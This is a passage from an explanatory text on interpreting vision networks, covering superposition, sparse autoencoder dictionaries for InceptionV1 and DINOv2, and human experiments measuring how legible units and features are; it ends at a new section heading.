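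Kim and colleagues applied their method to ResNet-50, VGG-16 and vision transformers, and used the graphs to trace the main routes behind correct answers, errors and responses to images altered to deceive the network. This covered far more than the circuits project did, but the graphs only show which concepts influence which. Researchers still have to do the slower work of finding out how the concepts combine.

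### From a few circuits to a whole network

The curve circuit shows that a network can build legible features from legible parts, but not how often this happens. If researchers had drawn ten units at random from InceptionV1 and understood them all, they could have been 95 per cent confident that at least 74 per cent of its units were understandable, because at 74 per cent the chance of understanding all ten is about 5 per cent. But Cammarata and colleagues chose the curve family because curves are easy to draw and the units that detect them lie only a few layers from the pixels, so their success is weak evidence about the average unit.

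By Olah's count, the project had examined thousands of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units by 2020 and understood about 3,000 "quite well", including around 80 per cent of the units in the early layers. The remaining 7,000 are mostly in the later layers, where the network goes from detecting parts and textures to identifying its 1,000 classes. The standard of understanding must also vary among the 3,000, because the ten curve units took months of study, after an initial estimate of a week, and nobody can have spent that long on each unit. In the talk where he gave this count, Olah also said that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network.

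Some of the missing 7,000 may be interpretable in another form. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers and found that at least some units that had been hard to interpret contribute to features that people can interpret. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco. Gabriel Goh and colleagues, whose study Shah summarises in the Alignment Newsletter, found units in CLIP for regions, famous people and emotions, but could not find one for San Francisco or any sign that the network combined "California" with "city". The San Francisco feature might likewise involve many units, as a direction spread over them.

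## Splitting activations into finer features

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts, so no single name fits it. For example, the InceptionV1 layer that contains the ten curve detectors also has a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Researchers have therefore tried to split a layer's activations into finer features that each have one meaning.

### Storing more features than units

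In the bar-and-loop network, two mixed units carried two features, so a weighted sum of the units could recover each shape exactly. The superposition hypothesis concerns a harder case, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data do this.

A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a large layer could hold far more features than units if the features can overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, where the presence of one feature changes the readings for others.

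Three features in two units are enough to show this. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each pair of numbers gives the activations of the two units when only that feature is present. When several features are present, their activations add up to h. To read feature i, the next layer computes the weighted sum dᵢ·h. When only one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are cos 120° = −1/2. The −1/2 is interference, and applying a ReLU to the readings removes it.

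| Features present | Activations of the two units | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The triangular arrangement reads a feature perfectly when it is the only one present, halves the readings when two are present, and gives zero for all three when they occur together. It therefore suits rare features. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving features 1 and 2 a unit each and always guessing p for feature 3 has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.05, the triangle's error is about a twelfth of that. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and for more common features the triangle has the higher error.

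The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained behaved similarly. A network with two units and five features of differing importance stored only the two most important features when the features were usually present. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had units. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, which fits Olah and colleagues' suggestion that InceptionV1 can store cars in its dog units because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same patch of an image.

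Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) offers a theory of why features form such regular shapes, but it also covers only toy models. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. A polysemantic unit is weak evidence for superposition, because units p and q in the bar-and-loop network were mixed even though the network had enough space.

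### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer does store many rare features along overlapping directions, it should be possible to work backwards from the activations to the directions. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with a small additional network:

1. Run the classifier on many images and record the list of activations, h, at individual positions or for individual tokens. The classifier's own weights stay fixed throughout.
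2. Encode each list as z = ReLU(Wh + c), where W and c are learned weights and biases. The list z has one number for each dictionary entry, and there are usually many more entries than units.
3. Apply a sparsity rule. One common rule adds a penalty, λ(z₁ + z₂ + …), to the loss. Another, called TopK, keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.
4. Reconstruct the activations as ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the learned direction of entry i and b is a constant. The directions make up the dictionary.
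5. Calculate the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the reconstruction. Adjust W, c, b and the directions by gradient descent to lower this loss plus any penalty, and repeat.

Without the sparsity rule, the autoencoder could just copy the activations. The rule favors a dictionary that contains the features' own directions. In the triangle, entry d₂ can reconstruct feature 2 by itself with a coefficient of 1. Entries along the axes of the two units would need coefficients of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37, so the penalty would be larger.

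Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as R², the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. An R² of 1 means the reconstruction matches the activations exactly.

Training doesn't name the entries, so researchers interpret them as they do units, by looking at the photographs and synthetic images that activate them strongly. This method has the same weaknesses for entries as for units. Zhou and colleagues (2026) add that features are harder to name in vision than in language, because images have no ready-made pieces comparable to words.

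### Clustering and matrix factorisation

Sparse autoencoders are a recent version of an older approach. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, show that several methods of extracting concepts solve the same problem under different constraints. All of them choose Z and D to minimise

‖A − ZDᵀ‖²

where A holds the recorded activations, D the dictionary and Z the amount of each entry in each recorded list.

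ACE, from 2019, uses k-means clustering, which represents each list of activations only by the centre of its cluster. A patch showing a striped wheel can therefore go into a cluster for stripes, wheels or striped wheels, but it can't go into both the stripes cluster and the wheels cluster.

CRAFT, from 2023, uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows mixtures but no negative numbers in Z or D. The same patch could then be 0.6 of a stripe entry plus 0.8 of a wheel entry. Because entries can't cancel each other out, they tend to behave like parts that add up to a whole. The method works only on layers whose activations are never negative, although variants exist for other layers.

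A sparse autoencoder also allows mixtures, but it limits how many entries can be active and uses an encoder to calculate the amount of each. Researchers can train it on small batches of data, as they do other neural networks, so it can handle hundreds of millions of tokens and very large dictionaries.

### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as each layer has units. The network's ten known curve-detecting units leave gaps between the orientations they cover. Gorton tested the features on drawn curves, as in the original curve-detector study, and found some that matched the known units and others that filled several of the gaps.

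This is good evidence that the layer contains directions for the missing orientations, but weaker evidence that the network uses them as separate features. A curve halfway between two units' preferred orientations may partly activate both, so a weighted sum of the two could respond best to the orientation in between even if no later unit uses that sum.

The autoencoders also split units with several meanings. One unit, which responded to boundaries and most strongly to those with fur on one side, split into an entry for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur. The double-curve unit split mainly into three entries, one for each of the two orientations and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third entry was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. In these, the double-curve entry was weaker and the two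 single-curve entries were stronger, as expected if the unit combined two separate features.

To check that people could understand these entries, Gorton sampled photographs from ten activation ranges, from zero to the maximum, instead of relying on the highest activations. But Gorton presents selected examples and does not try to show systematically that they are typical. The study also does not report how accurately the entries reconstruct the original activations.

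Most of the work on the last two layers used only one branch of each layer, assuming that features stay within a branch. Gorton later trained an autoencoder on the whole layer that contains the curve detectors. Even the feature most concentrated in the curve branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of features spread over multiple layers. An autoencoder trained on one branch or one layer can therefore miss features or capture only part of them.

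### Vision transformers

The largest of these dictionaries has 32,000 entries. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained it on the activations of DINOv2, a general vision model that learned from unlabeled images. DINOv2 has 768 units per token, so the dictionary has about 42 entries per unit. With about eight entries active per token, it reconstructed the activations with an R² above 0.88.

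They then asked which entries matter for particular tasks. A linear classifier on top of DINOv2 computes the score for a class as w·h, where w is the list of weights for that class. Replacing h with its reconstruction splits the score into a constant plus a contribution from each entry:

contribution of entry i = zᵢ(dᵢ·w)

An entry therefore raises the score if it is active and its direction agrees with the weights for the class.

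For many ImageNet classes, the most important entries included objects, parts of objects, and a type that Fel, Wang and colleagues call "Elsewhere". In photographs of rabbits, one such entry was active over much of the image but not on the rabbit. The activity disappeared when they masked the rabbit, so the entry was not just detecting background. People can describe this feature as "there is a rabbit, but not here", though few would propose it as a step towards recognising a rabbit. It could hardly be an early step, since the rabbit must already have influenced the tokens for other parts of the image.

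Other tasks used more familiar features. The 50 most important entries for marking out objects were all active along boundaries. Those for judging depth fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in how fine the texture was. Hundreds of entries were active only on DINOv2's register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch. Many of these entries seemed to respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur.

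Fel, Lubana and colleagues used another dictionary for DINOv2, with 16,000 entries. They found one entry for the shadows of dogs and another that was active for barbers but not their clients. Rabbits' ears, faces and paws had separate entries, which is close to the parts expected from the textbook hierarchy.

These examples were chosen from thousands of entries. Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers more broadly, using dictionaries of 3,840 entries for the smallest model and 7,680 for the others. The dictionaries' R² ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. The researchers selected entries by their importance to the classifier on a fixed set of photographs, and people could often locate and describe what these entries responded to.

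### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

A dictionary is poor evidence about a network if retraining the autoencoder gives a different dictionary. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same data four times, changing only the random seed. They paired the entries from different runs to get the best overall match and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The table gives their results for DINOv2 with dictionaries of 2,000 entries.

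| Method | R² | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.67 | 0.925 |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 0.55 | 0.933 |
| Sparse autoencoder with a penalty | 0.84 | 0.710 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.542 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.89 | 0.927 |

They suggest that an average similarity of around 0.5 means that roughly half the concepts reappear in a new run and half are replaced. But the average would also be 0.5 if every entry had turned by 60 degrees. Colin and colleagues instead counted the entries that had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.5 in a second dictionary, and found between 50 and 84 per cent, depending on the model. That threshold is lenient but far above chance, since two random directions among 768 units typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in size.

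The archetypal autoencoder is the main reply to this objection. It requires every entry to be a weighted average of real activations or, in the relaxed version, close to one. In practice, the entries are built from the centres of 32,000 clusters. This makes the dictionary much more stable with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Some of that stability comes from the constraint itself, because the entries can't move far from averages of the same data. The two factorisation methods were just as stable but reconstructed the activations badly, so a stable method can still be inaccurate.

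Fel, Lubana and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which the right answers were known. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether a single dictionary entry could indicate the presence of each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder was correct 94 per cent of the time and the TopK autoencoder 81 per cent. The TopK result is less impressive than it looks, because in a set of 20 equally common objects, an entry that was never active would be correct 80 per cent of the time. The test was also easier than real use because the researchers gave each dictionary exactly as many entries as there were objects.

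### Dense entries, dead entries and leftover error

Some entries are active too often to fit the idea of rare features. Three in the 32,000-entry dictionary were active across the whole dataset, and Colin and colleagues excluded any entry that was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. These dense entries aren't necessarily errors. The three in DINOv2 indicated whether a token was at the left, right or bottom of the image, and every patch has a position. People can understand these entries, but they show that not all of a layer's contents are sparse.

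Dead entries, which are never active, waste space in the dictionary. At most 2.5 per cent of entries were dead in the six transformers, so this was not a serious problem there.

The leftover error is more serious. R² values of 0.88 and 0.71 leave 12 and 29 per cent of the variation unexplained. If r is the difference between the activations and their reconstruction, the class score includes a term w·r that no dictionary entry accounts for. This term can be large even when r is small, if r points in the same direction as w. A better test than R² is to give the classifier the reconstruction in place of the original activations and count how many answers change. Even if none change, the dictionary may divide the activations in the wrong way.

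### The choice of dictionary size

Researchers choose how many entries the autoencoder has, and this affects which features they find. In the triangle, d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃. A fourth entry with direction −d₃ could represent features 1 and 2 with a single coefficient of 1, instead of two coefficients that add up to 2. The sparsity penalty would favour this combined entry if the two features often appeared together, even though the layer stores them separately.

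The effect of dictionary size also depends on the method. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured how closely the nearest dictionary entry matched each class's weights in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Increasing the TopK dictionary from 512 entries to 32,000 left the average similarity at 0.17. For the loosest version of the archetypal autoencoder, the similarity rose from 0.12 to 0.56.

One reasonable reply is that dictionaries of different sizes describe the same layer at different levels of detail, so a small one might have an entry for rabbits and a large one separate entries for their ears and paws. But then we can't use the number of entries to determine how many features a network has. This is especially awkward for curves, because their orientation varies continuously. A larger dictionary could keep adding curve detectors for orientations in between, with no obvious place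 to stop.

### Whether features are directions

All these dictionaries are based on the assumption that a feature is a direction, and that more of the feature means a larger activation along it. One practical reason for this, according to Elhage and colleagues, is that units compute weighted sums, so a later unit can extract a feature in one step if it is stored as a direction.

Fel, Wang and colleagues started from the same assumption but came to doubt that it was enough. The entries important for a given task were more alike than random entries. Some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as the entries for white and black shirts. Within a single image, the tokens formed a smooth, connected shape with few dimensions, even after the researchers removed the effect of position.

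The opposite pairs are not strong evidence against superposition, since the toy networks also represented features that never occurred together as opposite directions. The smooth shapes are harder to explain with a list of separate directions.

One proposal is that a token is a sum of several weighted averages, each taken over a set of landmarks. The token for an image patch might be near "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. Transformers suit this arrangement because each attention head, which mixes information between tokens, outputs a weighted average, and the layer adds these outputs. A concept would then be a region around a landmark. Moving a token in a fixed direction would make it more rabbit-like only up to a point, after which the activations would no longer resemble those for any real image.

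In one test, ten landmarks per image reconstructed the tokens about as well as a sparse autoencoder. But it is easier to reconstruct an image from landmarks chosen for it than from a dictionary shared by all images. Fel, Wang and colleagues describe their results as compatible with the proposal rather than proof of it.

### From dictionary entries to subtasks

Dictionaries provide the most support for detection. They recover features that people can understand but that no single unit represents. The curve entries and collages show this with controlled images as well as photographs.

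The evidence that a network uses the entries is good at the end of the network, where a linear classifier's score divides exactly into contributions from the entries and the leftover error. In earlier layers, researchers have to remove an entry by subtracting its direction from the activations, then run the rest of the network. Superposition makes the result harder to interpret. When features 1 and 2 of the triangle are both present, completely removing feature 1 raises the reading for feature 2 from 1/2 to 1. The network's answer could therefore change even if it depended only on feature 2.

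Explaining how features are built from earlier ones takes more than a dictionary for one layer. Kim and colleagues' graphs connect entries in successive layers but leave out the rule that combines them. Gorton's new curve detectors would be a good place to look for such a rule. If they belong to the same family as the known curve units, their incoming weights should form the same arc of shorter curves, rotated to the missing orientation.

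## Experiments with human observers

Whether a feature is legible depends on what people can do with it, but in most work so far, a few researchers chose the labels themselves or relied on a score such as IoU. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, point out that nobody can give necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories. They therefore treat interpretability as something to measure from people's judgements. Scores calculated without people are a doubtful substitute for these judgements. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared the two for explanation methods and found that the calculated scores did not represent what matters for human interpretation.

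The experiments below use the methods of psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people respond to controlled stimuli.

### Matching photographs to a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that most later studies adapted. Each trial concerns one channel of InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors. The participant sees nine images on the right of the screen that activate the channel strongly and nine on the left that activate it weakly. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one of each kind, and the participant picks the one that belongs with the images on the right. The task is called a forced choice because participants can't answer "don't know", and it doesn't require them to describe the feature in words.

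Someone who guesses will be right half the time, so raw accuracy overstates what people know. If they know the answer in a share k of trials and otherwise score a baseline b, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)b, which gives k = (accuracy − b)/(1 − b)

With b = 0.5, an accuracy of 75 per cent means that people knew the answer in only half the trials.

Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the reference images were synthetic, made by feature visualisation, and 92 per cent of the time when the images were ordinary photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. By the formula, they knew the answer in 64 per cent of trials with synthetic images and 84 per cent with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72 per cent right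 with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Channels that had been hand-picked as easy to interpret were only slightly easier than random ones.

Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs as a simple baseline, and the result surprised them. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply, fairly, that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. However, the task can't show whether a participant has found the property that activates the channel or something that usually accompanies it. In the earlier example of a unit that responded to baseballs, or perhaps only to stripes, anyone shown nine baseballs would correctly choose a tenth without thinking about stripes.

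### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested for this more specific knowledge. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, they should choose the copy in which the head is visible.

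Fifty online workers took part in each of five groups. Workers without reference images were right 60 per cent of the time. Those with synthetic images were right about 67 per cent of the time, and those with photographs or other kinds of reference image 66 to 67 per cent. With b = 0.60, an accuracy of 67 per cent means that workers got the answer from the reference images in about 18 per cent of trials. Two rules that do not depend on the unit, keeping the main object visible and covering the plainer part of the picture, were each right 63 per cent of the time.

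Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better. But the square had a fixed size, so it may often have covered too much or too little to isolate the relevant part. Accuracy was also higher when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more. Even so, people gained far less from the reference images here than in the matching task, which suggests that they can recognise the photographs that strongly activate a unit without knowing what in them causes the activation.

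### Nine networks and harder images

Larger networks might be easier to understand than InceptionV1, because they have more units and so less need to store several features in each. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports results from the matching task for 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 people judging each unit. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images.

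Neither kind of scale improved people's accuracy. With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. People did slightly better with InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine, than with the newest designs. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for all nine.

More seriously, units that were easy to match with the most extreme test photographs were not reliably easy with less extreme ones. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on two of the networks. They kept the reference images the same but drew the strongly activating test image from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

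This fits the butterfly unit, whose top 60 images gave a misleading impression of what activated it. An image at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. If people can't recognise such an image as one of the unit's, their idea of the unit covers only a tiny part of its activity.

### An automatic substitute for participants

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000. Automated methods in general, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, assume that human analysis is the bottleneck. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. Let a be the test image that activates the unit strongly and b the one that activates it weakly, and let H and L be the sets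 of reference images with high and low activations. The program calculates

probability of a correct choice = σ(α[(s(a, H) − s(a, L)) − (s(b, H) − s(b, L))])

Here s is the average similarity between a test image and a reference set, computed by a network trained to match people's similarity judgements, and α controls how strongly the program's probability depends on the difference in brackets. Suppose a has a similarity of 0.6 to H and 0.3 to L, while b has 0.3 to H and 0.4 to L. The bracket is then 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, and with α = 6 the probability is about 0.92. A unit's score is the average over 20 such trials.

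The scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.80 for single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 expected given the noise in the human data. For whole networks, the correlation was 0.98. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to pick units that should be very easy or very hard, and tests with new participants confirmed these predictions.

The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Most of the difference between networks came from their least interpretable units. When one network was tracked during training, its score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learned simple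 detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaced them with more complex ones.

The program's success also raises a doubt about the task. The program reproduces human scores almost as well as the noise allows by measuring only which pictures look alike. People, like the program, might be comparing pictures without forming a hypothesis about what a unit detects.

### Right answers without understanding

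Colin and colleagues tested how well people do the matching task when they cannot learn what the unit responds to. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000 by how strongly they activate the unit. These carry almost no information about the feature, so participants should have scored 50 per cent. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0 per cent for a 50-layer residual network, ResNet-50, and 46 people scored 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Both results are significantly above chance.

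The weakly activating images make this possible. If they all show corn and one of the test photographs also shows corn, a participant can infer that the other photograph is the answer without knowing what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues could not have detected this shortcut from the group that saw no reference images, because that group didn't see the weakly activating images either.

The shortcut matters for comparisons between networks. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32, but the ranking changes with the way the scores are corrected for the new baselines of 60 and 53.6 per cent. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and between 26 and 27 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. The formula for k gives (0.83 − 0.60)/0.40 for ResNet-50 and (0.80 − 0.536)/0.464 for ViT-B/32, both about 57 per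 cent. The safer conclusion is that the original ranking had no firm basis. The automatic scores are open to the same doubt, since the program also uses the weakly activating images and its designers tuned and validated it against people who could take the shortcut.

### Units compared with dictionary entries

The experiments above judged every network by its single units. If a layer stores its features as directions, this may make the network seem harder to understand than it is. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single units with directions, using 16,835 responses from 481 participants. It adapted the matching task and controlled for people relying on the general subject of the images.

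The researchers started with 80 units from each of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to find ten directions in that layer's activations. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest in those photographs. If a unit responded to both buses and lemons, for instance, the chosen direction might respond to buses alone. Separate groups of participants then judged the units and the directions.

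People did better with the directions in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50 spreads its features over more units than VGG-16 does, and its features proved easier to understand than VGG-16's only when participants judged directions.

This is the best human evidence that splitting activations into directions helps. The comparison slightly favors the directions, because the method picks the most common pattern among a unit's top photographs and leaves out the rest, while the unit is judged on all of them. Someone can understand the bus direction without knowing that the unit's top photographs also include lemons. Zimmermann and colleagues used their automatic score to compare a layer's units with entries from two kinds of sparse autoencoder, and found no systematic gain from the autoencoders. They describe that test as exploratory, and it used different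 dictionaries and a different way of judging them, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

For their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues dropped the forced choice and used entries from sparse autoencoders instead of units. To compare similar features across models, they chose 559 photographs covering a wide range of categories and, for each model, took the three entries that mattered most to the classifier's answer on each photograph. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model. About 440 people took part online, and the analysis covers some 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the attention and practice checks.

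Participants saw a synthetic image of the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and a heat map for each photograph showing where the feature was active. In the localising task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the describing task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The score for a click depends on the heat map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share of pixels below the map's average value. Then

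score = p/(2m) if p is less than m, and otherwise 1/2 + (p − m)/(2(1 − m))

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1. The score for a click in between depends on m, the share of pixels that are cooler than average. On a diffuse map with m = 0.5, a click on a pixel hotter than 90 per cent of the others scores 0.9. On a map with one small hot spot, where m might be 0.8, the same click scores 0.75, because hitting the general area of a small target is less of an achievement.

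A purely random click has an expected score of 0.75 − m/2. This is 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level, for the diffuse map, but 0.35 for the map with the hot spot. Real participants also don't click at random. They probably favour the main object, as in the covering experiment, where doing so was enough to beat guessing. A group who saw only the new photograph would give a better baseline.

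The descriptions are scored for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is CLIP's similarity score between a description and small crops of the nine photographs, taken around the hottest point in each. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and mismatched pairs averaged 0.19. Agreement is a language model's similarity score between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The table gives the results, with localising scores multiplied by 100. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised (they learned from category labels), and ViT-S is the smaller. The other four are general-purpose models the same size as ViT-B. The second column gives scores for the same clicks against heat maps from a different method.

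| Model | Localising | Localising, other heat maps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

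ViT-B beat every general-purpose model on localising, plausibility and agreement. Its lead depends partly on how the heat maps are made. The study treats them as the truth about where a feature is active, but they are estimates. With the other method of making them, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remain at the bottom with both methods. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports the same pattern for the localising task, but it comes from the same group, so it is not an independent replication.

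Confidence was a poor guide to understanding. Of the six, people felt surest about DINOv2, which came last on localising and agreement and second to last on plausibility. The average confidence ratings only ranged from 3.38 to 3.68, though, so their order is weak evidence. The "Elsewhere" entries described earlier might explain some of the mismatch. A participant who sees nine rabbits could confidently write "rabbit" for a feature that is active everywhere except on the rabbit, and then click in the wrong place.

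### Which properties predicted legibility

The models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas were the easiest to understand. Colin and colleagues measured this with an index for a heat map x of n pixels:

H = (√n − (sum of the values)/√(sum of the squared values))/(√n − 1)

For a map of four pixels, the index is 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0), about 0.59 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and 0 for (1, 1, 1, 1). Across the six models, the average index correlated at 0.91 with localising, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Their explanation is that a small active area gives people something definite to look at, whereas a diffuse one leaves them to guess what its parts have in common. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encouraged local features, scored well above DINOv2, which supports this explanation.

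The correlation with localising is partly circular because the index and the correct answers for the clicks both come from the same heat maps. The correlation with agreement is more convincing because agreement is scored without the heat maps, although participants did see them. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood the unit. They compared single units rather than the averages of whole models, so the effect may exist only between models or only for dictionary entries.

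On a data set of people's judgements about how alike broad categories of object are, models that matched those judgements more closely also had more legible features, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.85. Agreement with people on finer distinctions, such as which of two butterflies is more like a third, did not predict legibility, and neither did relying on the same parts of an image as people do.

Accuracy on ImageNet, accuracy at marking out objects, and the ability to group the parts of one object did not predict legibility either. Colin and colleagues conclude that the properties that make a model useful are largely separate from those that make it legible. The bar-and-loop network gave reason to expect this, since legible and mixed units gave identical answers there. A diffuse feature that blends an object with its surroundings may also help with classification yet be hard to name.

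However, six models are too few to establish that there is no relationship. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy ran from −0.48 to −0.60, and the one between marking out objects and plausibility was −0.77. None is significant, but all are negative, like the correlation in the automatic survey of 835 networks. There is therefore no reason here to expect more accurate models to be more legible, and they may be less so.

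Colin and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models may develop "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. A simpler possible explanation is that features close to a set of named categories are easier to name. The supervised models learned to predict categories that people had named, and the study looked only at the last layer of features before the classifier.

### Naming a feature and understanding the classifier

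Testing only the last layer also limits what the study can show about subtasks. Participants never saw features from earlier layers, where edges, strokes and wheels should appear if they appear at all. If everyone calls a last-layer feature "rabbit's ear", that is a good sign that the network detects rabbits' ears, but it doesn't show what the network built the feature from.

The results also depend on who takes part. All the participants in the 2026 study were native English speakers recruited online. Experts in neural networks do no better at matching, which suggests that the task doesn't require technical knowledge, though it may require knowledge of what the images show. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and a breeder might have a precise word for a feature that most people would call "fur". Low agreement can therefore mean that the participants lacked a concept that other people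 have.

Naming a feature correctly is not enough to understand the classifier. Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered to the classifier's answers, but they never asked participants to predict an answer. Someone could name all three features chosen for a photograph and still not know which label those features favoured, how much each one counted, or what the other active features contributed. People shown nine photographs of complete cars would also give the same name to the two possible car features described earlier, even though one needs both wheels and windows and the other needs only one of the two.

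To test that further understanding, researchers could show people the features and ask them to predict how the classifier will label new photographs, including ones it gets wrong. They would have to compare these predictions with those of people who saw only the photographs, since anyone can guess that a good classifier will label a rabbit correctly. Colin and colleagues warn that a model whose features are easier to understand may still fail on images unlike those it was trained on.

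## Tests with altered images

Researchers can also test a network without access to its weights, by altering the images and recording how its outputs change. If accuracy falls when colour is removed from the photographs, the classifier was using colour. People can take the same test, so researchers can compare them with networks directly.

Like data planing, such a test shows what information a classifier uses but not how the network represents it. For instance, it could not distinguish the legible and mixed versions of the bar-and-loop network, because both give the same score for every image. A negative result can be more conclusive. If erasing loops never changed the network's answers, detecting loops would not be necessary, whatever the hidden units looked like.

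### A cat with an elephant's skin

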